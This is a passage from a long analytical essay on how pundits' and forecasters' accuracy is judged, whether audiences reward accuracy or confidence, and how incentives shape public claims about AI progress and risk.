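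Hanson suggested scoring only the conditional forecasts whose conditions came true, but noted in Cato Unbound that this requires many more forecasts. It takes about 194 scored forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from someone flipping a coin. If each forecast depended on a policy being adopted, and governments adopted one in four of those policies, the forecaster would have to make about 776 forecasts.

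Even that would not answer the questions Cochrane cares about most. Measuring how much a stimulus adds to growth means comparing the economy with the stimulus to the same economy without it, and only one of these ever exists. If growth turns out to be 2%, one economist can say it would have been 1% without the stimulus and another can say 3%. A Brier score cannot show which of them is right, though economists have other ways to study such effects, such as comparing similar places with different policies.

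Cochrane also limits his defence. He says economists know the general effects of taxes, tariffs and minimum wages, but that "assigning numbers is a lot harder". He praises forecasters for checking their results, but specifies that he means real forecasters, "not the clowns on TV".

### Combining theory with local knowledge

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita recommends a mixture of fox and hedgehog. He thinks experts on a country know many useful facts but draw unreliable conclusions from them, because they lack a common theory and their personal beliefs affect which facts they use. He therefore asks them only about the present state of a decision: who wants to influence it, what each of those people wants, how much they care, how flexible they are and how much power they have. He enters the answers into a model based on game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result also depends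 on other people's choices. The model predicts how the people trying to influence the decision will bargain and what they will settle on.

According to Bueno de Mesquita, the CIA and academic specialists say methods like his are right about 90% of the time. He also says that in May 2010 he told an investment group that Hosni Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement within a year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell in February 2011, though the army took power first and the Brotherhood won the presidency only in 2012. The forecast is impressive, but it is poor evidence for combining theory with detailed knowledge, because he says he made it from theory, without relying on detailed knowledge of Egypt.

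Gardner and Tetlock thought Bueno de Mesquita might well be right, but wanted a neutral referee to test his method against strong rivals. A model could beat 80% of the experts who supplied its facts and still add nothing, because the average of those experts' own forecasts often does just as well. Bueno de Mesquita had already said in *The Tests Are Underway*, a reply to Hanson in Cato Unbound, that he had given Tetlock dozens of his students' studies to compare with other predictions, and that academics could use his software for free. He was much more willing to be tested than most famous forecasters are, but that doesn't tell us how his model would do against the experts' average forecast.

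### Bold hits and false alarms

Gardner and Tetlock think a better defence of hedgehogs is that they make a disproportionate share of the correct forecasts of dramatic events. When an economy suddenly collapses, a hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether the correct forecasts make up for these is a value judgment.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical figures based roughly on tournament results. They compare ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, whom Tetlock's team selected for their top scores in earlier tournaments. Either group can catch more events by sounding the alarm at a lower probability, but will then raise more false alarms:

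| Share of events caught | Superforecasters: share of non-events that set off a false alarm | Ordinary forecasters: the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Suppose ten out of 100 tense situations lead to war. A superforecaster who catches half of the wars will raise about 14 false alarms. To catch 84%, she will raise about 45, which is nine more for each additional war she catches. To catch 99%, she will raise another 24 false alarms for each additional war. Of these three options, the first is best if missing a war is five times as bad as a false alarm, the second if it is 15 times as bad, and the third if it is 50 times as bad. She knows the same amount in every case, so we cannot tell from data on her accuracy which option she should choose.

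A forecaster can't justify a lack of skill by appealing to values, though. An ordinary forecaster who predicts 84% of the wars raises about a third more false alarms than a superforecaster who predicts the same share. Tetlock found that hedgehogs were worse than foxes at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so they probably also raise more false alarms for the same number of correct warnings. Someone who wants more warnings could instead listen to a fox and prepare for war whenever the fox puts the probability above 15%.

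This assumes that the fox is better at every level of caution, which isn't necessarily true. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), which discusses long-range forecasts that Tetlock's team collected, compares experts and non-experts in two fields. Experts on nuclear proliferation had fewer false alarms than non-experts for any share of events correctly predicted, however far ahead they were forecasting. On changes to national borders, the experts did better at some levels of caution and worse at others. The proliferation result also suggests that in some fields expertise adds more than Tetlock's first study implied.

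### The size of what is at stake

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, objects to judging forecasters by yes-or-no questions when the size of an event matters as well as whether it happens. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he repeats a story about a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up. The boss is furious to discover that the trader has bet on a fall. But the trader has not contradicted himself, because he thinks the likely rise would be small and the unlikely fall could be enormous.

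Suppose that a market rises by 1% in 95 months out of 100 and crashes by 30% in the other five. Someone who invests $100 at the start of every month gains $95 and loses $150, so she ends up $55 poorer, while someone who bets the same amount on a fall ends up $55 richer. Betting on a fall makes sense whenever the chance of a crash is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. Now compare two forecasters who each give the same probability every month:

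| Chance of a crash, according to the forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | What a client should do if she believes it | Her result after 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0491 | Invest | −$55 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | Bet on a fall | +$55 |

The first forecaster has the better Brier score because 1% is slightly closer than 10% to the true figure of 5%. But the second gives the more profitable advice, because 10% is above 3.2%, like the true figure, and 1% is below it.

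In *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to Taleb, Tetlock and his co-authors suggest using logarithmic scoring for rare disasters instead. In its simplest form, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. When a crash comes, the penalty is 4.6 for the person who said 1% and 2.3 for the person who said 10%. Over the 100 months, their average penalties are 0.24 and 0.22, so the second forecaster now does better. However, the logarithmic score doesn't account for the size of the crash either, so it won't always favour the more useful forecaster.

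Taleb's deeper point is that nobody knows in advance how large a crash or a war will be. Adults taller than two metres are mostly only a little taller, but wars that kill more than a million people can kill many times that number. He describes such "fat-tailed" quantities with a rule in which the chance of exceeding a large threshold K is proportional to K^(−α). The average size of the events above the threshold is then

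K × α / (α − 1)

If the tail exponent α is 3, the average event above the threshold is 1.5 times the threshold. If α is 1.15, as in one of Taleb's examples, it is 7.7 times the threshold. A forecaster could therefore perfectly estimate the chance of a war with over a million deaths and still badly underestimate how many deaths to expect. Taleb concludes that for some such quantities, a good record on yes-or-no questions may even indicate bad performance.

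Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. The organisers chose questions about the near future whose answers seemed between 10% and 90% likely, because forecasters could learn from the results. Tetlock and colleagues think these forecasts can still give early warning of something worse, as a forecast of small naval clashes might warn of a war. They admit that nobody had tested whether superforecasters can judge very rare events well. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, argue that expert judgment fails to reflect such risks and that tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods for assessing them.

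Little of this helps pundits. Taleb lists elections among the cases where a yes-or-no forecast is appropriate, although he excludes their economic effects. Tetlock and colleagues point out that *The Black Swan* praised Tetlock's earlier study for showing how badly calibrated political experts were. A commentator who says the market will crash seldom says by how much, or what he has bet on it, so his audience cannot tell whether following him would make money.

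### The record of the futurists

Long-range forecasts of technology have a bad name, and people often cite it as a reason to ignore predictions about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether they deserve it. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers whom he chose because they were not famous for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

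| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to score. Luu found better records among people with detailed knowledge of their subject, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But he had picked those people because he remembered them as accurate.

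The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people. Luu also graded more strictly, counting near misses as wrong, but this alone would not close the gap, since even Heinlein stays well above 10% in the last column of the table. A bigger problem may be deciding what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, while Luu refused to score such statements because they can never be wrong. Arb also originally gave Heinlein credit for predicting that one giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, apparently because planes have autopilots.

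Such judgments vary even when graders use the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model re-score some of Asimov's predictions on Arb's scale. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that could be matched.

Karnofsky and Luu both discuss Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019, which volunteers graded from "true" to "false". Karnofsky notes that over half of the grades were "false", but calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that only three of the predictions had an average grade that rounds to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, shows how much this count depends on the way the grades are combined. Three predictions count as true by the average grade, six by the median and 14 by the most common grade, though 14 is still only 13% of the total. The reply adds that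 predicting an unlikely event a year too early is a very different kind of miss from predicting one that never happens.

A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. In 1964 Asimov said that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books, which few people could have guessed. Some of Heinlein's successes were much easier, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Among the unambiguous predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. These results are Karnofsky's best evidence that long-range forecasting is not hopeless, although the graders had to judge the difficulty decades after the predictions were made.

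Karnofsky separates the ability to make interesting predictions from the ability to know how likely they are. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, got about 45% of its forecasts right. One of Karnofsky's colleagues thought the book presented them with 90% to 95% confidence. If Kahn and Wiener had given each forecast a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The same forecasts would have been reasonable, and perhaps useful, with a stated probability of 45%.

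### What the defences leave unexplained

Overconfidence is the main fault these defences cannot excuse. If Cochrane is right that nobody can foresee a recession, a good forecaster will give a modest probability and say why. The experts Tetlock studied were far too sure of their forecasts, and the world's unpredictability doesn't explain that.

The defences are also weakest for the forecasts that pundits are best known for. Kristol and Morris made simple predictions about who would win presidential elections or how much support a candidate would get, and they were wrong. These predictions were neither conditional forecasts nor bets on a rare disaster.

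Some forecasters who are often wrong may still deserve their audiences, because they explain causes well or because one correct warning from them is worth 20 false alarms. But viewers can't judge whether the warnings are worth the false alarms without knowing how many there were, and few pundits or broadcasters keep count. So even if every defence is sound, it remains unclear why audiences stay with a forecaster without knowing whether any of them applies. Researchers can investigate this by showing people forecasters' records and seeing whether they change whom they follow.

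## Whether audiences reward accuracy when they can see it

If Hanson is right that audiences mainly want things other than accuracy from pundits, showing them the pundits' track records should have little effect on whom they follow. If audiences want accuracy but can't recognise it, seeing track records should lead them to switch to more accurate forecasters. And if the problem is that editors pick inaccurate forecasters, people who choose for themselves should choose more accurate ones than those on television.

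Nobody has yet tested all of this on the audiences of real pundits. The evidence comes from two studies of whom people follow on social media, where track records are hard to find, and from laboratory experiments in which people could see how accurate an adviser was.

### Whom people follow online

Smith and Wooten (*Pundits*, 2013) studied sport because every game has a date and a clear result. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected over a billion tweets that mentioned a team or its city, then used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by the verb, so someone who wrote that one team would "destroy" another counted as more confident than someone who wrote "beat". They estimated how an account's accuracy and confidence were related to its number of followers, adjusting for the account's age and how often it posted.

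| | Extra followers for being right every time | Extra followers for being confident every time |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

The amateurs were people who described themselves as sports experts but lacked the badge that Twitter gave to well-known users. No editor had chosen them, and Twitter still showed posts in chronological order in 2012, so neither editors nor a ranking formula can explain their popularity. Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public, not the media.

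That is good evidence against blaming editors alone, but they may still be partly to blame. The professionals in the data already had media jobs, so comparing them with one another won't show whether networks mostly hire confident people.

The study is also observational, because Smith and Wooten did not decide who would sound confident. People with many followers may feel freer to boast, and people who write "annihilate" may be more fun to read whatever they predict. Most followers had probably started following before the playoffs, so these predictions can't have attracted them.

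Luck may also make the reward for accuracy look much smaller than it is. Smith and Wooten list six well-known accounts, which made between 9 and 39 predictions each. If accounts typically differ by three percentage points in long-run accuracy and each makes 30 predictions, luck alone would make their results differ by about nine points. An ordinary regression would then show a relationship between accuracy and followers only about a tenth as strong as the true one. A short sample probably measures someone's choice of verbs much more reliably than their accuracy.

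Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) had far more data on each person. In *Finfluencers*, they examined 72 million posts by over 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors. For each user, they calculated how much an investor would have gained or lost over the next 20 trading days by acting on the posts, compared with the normal return on shares of similar risk. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of each user's record was luck.

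Kakhbod and colleagues estimate that 28% of the users had real skill, with posts that beat the normal return by up to 2.6% a month on average, and that another 17% had none. The remaining 55% had negative skill, and anyone who followed their advice would have done about 2.3% a month worse than normal. The skilled users had fewer followers than the others. The researchers counted followers after the period covered by the posts, so people had had time to notice who was doing well.

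Skilled users also posted less often, were less upbeat and tended to go against recent price movements. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that people could have used these clues to identify skilled users but mostly ignored the clues. If so, the result supports Hanson. But the clues are weak. A user whose opinions were all positive was only about six percentage points less likely to be skilled than one whose opinions were all negative.

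Checking past returns would not have helped much either. The largest group of skilled users had an average advantage of about 1.5% a month, while the typical standard error of a user's measured return was 2.9%. With that much error, a user with that advantage would appear to have negative skill about 30% of the time. The StockTwits result is therefore at least as consistent with an audience that can't recognise skill as with one that doesn't care about it.

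### What feedback does to confident advisers

People often treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is sensible when confident people usually know more. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) used invented advisers to test what happens when confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

In the first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. More accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100. After each guess, an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body suggested a ten-pound range, and participants could revise their answer. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Over the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

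Confidence helped the accurate advisers a little. On a five-point scale of credibility, the confident ones scored 4.00 and the hesitant ones 3.67. But it hurt the inaccurate advisers, who scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if hesitant.

A second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Some participants got it free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets on each photograph. The researchers also measured influence, meaning how far people moved towards the adviser's answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

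| | Free feedback | No feedback | Feedback for a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility: accurate / inaccurate advisers | 4.34 / 2.69 | no significant difference | 3.35 / 3.06 |
| Credibility: confident / hesitant advisers | no significant difference | 3.54 / 3.20 | no significant difference |
| Influence: accurate / inaccurate advisers | 0.82 / 0.53 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
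| Influence: confident / hesitant advisers | no significant difference | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.54 |

People followed accurate advisers when feedback on accuracy was free, and confident ones when there was no feedback. When feedback cost something, they rated accurate advisers slightly higher but were still influenced more by confident ones. So people may sincerely say they value accuracy and still be swayed more by confidence.

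Confident advisers also attracted less scrutiny. Among people who had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with a hesitant adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. If pundits' audiences behave the same way, people will be least likely to check the records of the most overconfident pundits. That would help explain why so few people ask for track records, even if they would use one they were given.

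Hanson could fairly point out that over half of the participants who could buy feedback never did, although checking the adviser on the first photograph would have helped them with the other four. They cared about accuracy, but not enough to pay half of a photograph's maximum winnings to find out how accurate the adviser was.

Feedback in the laboratory was also much clearer than what a pundit's audience gets. An adviser whose claim to be 95% sure was justified would be wrong five times in a row only about once in three million attempts, so anyone who saw five straight misses could tell that the adviser was overconfident. Tetlock's experts, who were right about 70% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, would be much harder to catch, because someone with that record gets at least four out of five calls right more than half of the time.

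In an earlier experiment by Paul Price and Eric Stone, two advisers predicted whether shares would rise or fall. They always agreed on the direction, but one added 15 percentage points to the other's confidence. Both were right 18 times out of 24, and people favoured the overconfident adviser despite feedback. Sah and colleagues explain how this could happen. Suppose the moderate adviser said 75% every time and the other said 90%. The overconfident adviser would be closer to the outcome on all 18 successes, but would have the worse Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.19. Anyone who counted how often each adviser came closer would wrongly pick the overconfident one.

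### Confidence that nobody can disprove

Even clear feedback may not hurt a forecaster who shows confidence without stating it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare a confident person with a cautious one as a possible collaborator or adviser. The confident person either said how sure he or she was or showed it through manner, such as posture and tone of voice. In both cases, people preferred the confident person before they learned how well each had performed.

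When the results were poor, people thought less of someone who had claimed to be confident than of someone who had been cautious. But they still preferred someone who had shown confidence only through their manner to the cautious person. This preference disappeared when the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since someone who speaks loudly and sits up straight has not said "I am 95% sure" and can't be shown to be wrong in the same way.

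Television commentators often state even vague forecasts in a firm voice. In three studies that Tenney and colleagues describe, groups did not lower the status of overconfident members even after getting clear information about how well those members had performed. A published record might therefore do little harm to a pundit unless it shows exactly which claims failed.

Forecasters also have a reason to exaggerate when they compete for customers. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers selling their advice were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They became more overconfident when they had to compete with other sellers, including in a study where some advisers were better than others. This supports the view that forecasters adjust what they say to suit their audience,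 but they do so because buyers reward confidence. Adding more pundits to the market won't necessarily make them more honest.

### Hesitant people and uncertain forecasts

Pundits sometimes defend their certainty by saying that audiences dislike doubt. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 people, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

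People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. A forecaster can apparently say "There is a 60% chance of a recession" without losing her audience, as long as she says it confidently.

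This shifts some of the blame to editors. The television producer was annoyed by a guest without a price target, but viewers might have accepted one. It also counts against the idea that audiences demand certainty for its own sake. Smith and Wooten's results don't contradict this finding, because they measured confidence by forceful language, and Gaertig and Simmons also found that a confident manner helps.

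Forecasters can still lose credibility when they give low probabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) summarises work by Bagchi and Ince, who found that people judged a forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance of winning to be more accurate and trustworthy than one who gave it 30%, and assumed that the first had done more thorough research. Yet both forecasters are equally sure of the result and only favour different teams. A sports forecaster can avoid the problem by giving the favourite's chance of winning. Someone warning of a 10% chance of war can't do that so easily, because "a 90% chance of peace" doesn't sound like a warning.

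Some audiences may distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did badly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed certain. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. This suggests careful forecasters can attract an audience, though perhaps not the largest one.

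### Accuracy against agreement and self-belief

A pundit's audience has to choose whom to hear from, but the experiments on confidence mostly had people rate an adviser or decide how far to follow one. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), studied how people choose between advisers in nine experiments with 360 people. In six of them, participants answered questions about the dates of historical events. They got to know two computer-generated advisers in turn, with or without learning the right answers, and then chose which one to hear from on further questions.

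| Share of choices that went to | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| the more accurate adviser, over a less accurate one | 45% (not significantly different from half) | 67% |
| the adviser who agreed with them more, over one who agreed less | 63% | 52% (not significantly different from half) |
| an accurate adviser, over one who agreed with them | 49% (not significantly different from half) | 83% |

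The 83% is the best evidence that people reward accuracy when they can see it. Participants scored points for correct answers, but the points didn't affect their pay, so they were not choosing accuracy for money. Without feedback, they leaned towards agreement only when the alternative was an adviser who agreed with them less. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's idea that people use agreement as a clue to accuracy and need it less when they have a better clue. However, the fall from 63% to 52% is too small to rule out chance.

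The choice was also unusually easy, because the accurate adviser was typically off by about four years and the agreeable one by about 16. Only 31 people took part in the version with feedback, and few people have strong feelings about questions such as when Roger Bannister ran a four-minute mile. Politics is different, and in the experiments by Chopra and colleagues, voters seemed to care about agreement roughly as much as accuracy.

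People may also ignore a good record because they trust themselves more. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people made forecasts, mostly about sport, and then saw the forecast of a statistical model or a human adviser. Adding a range that showed how uncertain the forecast was made people slightly more likely to follow it, by about three percentage points in the sports studies. Showing them how the adviser had done in the past had mixed effects:

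- In one study, people who saw the record followed a good model nine points more often.
- In another, they followed a good model five points less often.
- In a third, the advice was random, and they followed it four points less often, which was sensible.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that the increase in the first case may have come from the record's information about typical scores. In the second case, people may have lost faith in the model after seeing it make mistakes. People did respond somewhat to quality, since in a separate study they followed good advice eight points more often than random advice. But in one basketball study, participants had to choose between all of the model's forecasts and all of their own. Over 80% chose their own, even though the model was more accurate and they had seen its record.

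Publishing track records may not do much to change which pundits people follow. Viewers who overestimate their own judgment may think they could forecast as well as a good forecaster and decide that she isn't worth following. To judge her record fairly, they would need to see how other forecasters did on the same questions.

### A field experiment

The laboratory results mostly support the view that audiences can't tell who is accurate, but the participants had no loyalty to the advisers and no reason to find them entertaining. A better test would add track records to a platform where people already follow forecasters, such as StockTwits, whose users make many checkable predictions and have no editors. Kakhbod and colleagues estimate from a model that tracking quality on the platform would help skilled users gain followers, but only an experiment can show whether it would.

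The platform could randomly divide its users into three groups. One would see forecasters' profiles as they are now. Another would see a score on each profile, compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. The last would have to click a link to see it. Researchers would then count whom people followed, unfollowed and kept reading over the next year. The likely results depend on what audiences want:

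| What audiences want or do | When the score is on display | When the score is a click away |
|---|---|---|
| They don't care about accuracy | They follow the same people as before | Few of them click |
| They want accuracy but can't recognise it | They move to more accurate forecasters | Those who click move |
| They rely on confidence unless checking is easy | They move to more accurate forecasters | They seldom check confident forecasters, who keep their followers |
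| They want accuracy and agreement | They move mainly to accurate forecasters who share their views | Those who click do the same |

The profiles in the comparison group should show some other number, such as how long the forecaster has been a member, in case any new badge attracts attention. To measure the effect of editors, the platform could also let editors recommend forecasters to some users and show other users a random selection, then compare the accuracy of the forecasters each group follows.

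The experiment would have to be large. If 2% of people who see an accurate forecaster's profile decide to follow her, and a displayed score raises this to 2.2%, the experiment would need about 81,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But StockTwits has over six million registered users. A political version would be harder to run, because few commentators make enough clear predictions to be scored.

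## Whether the same forces shape public claims about AI

People who make public forecasts about AI face many of the same pressures as pundits. Most of them run AI companies, work for one, campaign about the risks or criticise the industry, so they have money or standing at stake in what the public believes. Some argue that this leads them to exaggerate AI's power and danger, because doing so attracts investment, attention and favourable laws. Others argue that the people who know most say less than they believe, because they fear looking alarmist or losing their jobs.

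### The case that the claims are inflated

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known critics of AI hype. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) blames the hype on companies with products to sell, researchers who oversell their results and journalists who repeat their claims. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They also think warnings can be hype. They criticised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because they thought it exaggerated what the models could do.

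Large claims about AI can attract money. Recursive, a start-up working on AI that improves itself, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Investors would have little reason to pay that much if they expected self-improving AI to be decades away.

Warnings of danger can also benefit the leading AI companies if they result in laws that favour those companies. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", where an industry bends regulation to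 its own advantage.

Sacks's charge is more plausible for some of these proposals than for others. If assessments and testing cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The waiting period, by contrast, would mainly restrain whichever company had the strongest model. Anthropic might still gain from it if the rule also held back rivals that were about to overtake it.

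### The case that the claims are held down

Some people in the industry have described what kept them quiet. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. The company later dropped the condition.

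These cases are about contracts and loyalty. There is less evidence that researchers keep quiet because they fear ridicule. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. So worry extends well beyond the people who campaign about it. But the survey did not compare these answers with what the same researchers said in public, so it cannot show whether they were hiding their views.

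A better-documented case of possible understatement comes from Anthropic. In a public report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

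Anthropic had a good reason for its wording. It thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also had a reason to prefer a low number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A higher public estimate would have made it harder for Anthropic to deny that they had.

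Anthropic has also published a number that makes AI's contribution look larger. *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Readers might suspect Anthropic of exaggerating AI's contribution if they saw only the eightfold figure, or of understating it if they saw only "not yet by a factor of 2".

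A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive to make it, and its weight as evidence depends on how much more often the speaker would make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, hearing the claim should raise the listener's estimate only to 60%. If the company instead asked for limits on its own research, which it would do 30% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not, the estimate should rise to 75%. Sacks in effect disputes the 10%, because he thinks a company would ask for such limits even if the speed-up were not real.

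### Entertainment

Kokotajlo later wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake human beings. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to several newspaper articles about *AI 2027*, including one that the *Daily Mirror* headlined "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

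Company heads also make dramatic comparisons, though usually about AI's benefits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI's impact could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. The commentary *demis hassabis on the new coming age* quotes this and criticises him for leaving other things unsaid. If that is fair, Hassabis inflates some claims and holds back others. Sceptics need an audience too, and Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* would probably have sold fewer copies under a milder title.

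It is less clear that fear itself attracts readers. In the Upworthy experiments, words associated with fear reduced clicks, so editors who choose frightening headlines about AI may be misjudging their readers.

### Affiliation

Lifland is unusually frank about how his colleagues affected his forecasts. In 2021 he gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. He says he was applying a rule of thumb that people who work on AI and AI safety tend to expect it too soon. By January 2024 he had moved that date to 2038, and by the middle of that year to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why he made the last change, but thinks it was at least partly because he was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

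Lifland may have learned something from those people. He had already admitted in 2022 that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two well-known tests. But his account shows that affiliation can push a forecast in either direction without any dishonesty. He first discounted a group's views because of who belonged to it, then moved towards those views after joining.

Sceptics can also judge a claim by its source. Some dismissed Anthropic's article on self-improvement as marketing because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sale is a reason to check the article's figures, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

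Employees of AI companies have the strongest ties because their pay and friendships depend on the company, but some still resign over disagreements. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist, resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts. People who leave can speak more freely, but they may have new allies to please.

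### Reputation

A forecaster who predicts rapid AI progress and gives a date takes a visible risk. When *AI 2027* came out, some people who share its authors' concerns thought the title sacrificed their credibility, because critics would hold it against them if 2027 passed uneventfully. A cautious estimate may seem safer, especially if colleagues are making similar ones.

But forecasters can also lose standing for cautious estimates. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz was surprised that the estimate surprised them, and told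 readers who had to change their minds that their earlier estimates had been a mistake.

Researchers may give low estimates like these because they fear looking alarmist, but honest error would explain the estimates just as well. People who work on AI safety, as Greenblatt does, have less reason than most to avoid sounding worried. Showing that reputation was the cause would require anonymous forecasts from the same people.

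The safest claim for a company head to make depends on the audience. Investors may reward a claim that AI is speeding up research, while regulators may treat the same claim as a reason to intervene.

### Who gets quoted

News coverage of AI has relied heavily on the industry. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60% of 760 articles from six British news outlets were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed.

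In a less formal review in 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan went through more than 50 articles from major outlets and listed 18 recurring faults, one of which was treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral. They chose articles to illustrate faults, so their list does not show how common each one is. Industry sources could also push coverage in either direction, since a company may want to promote its products and play down their dangers.

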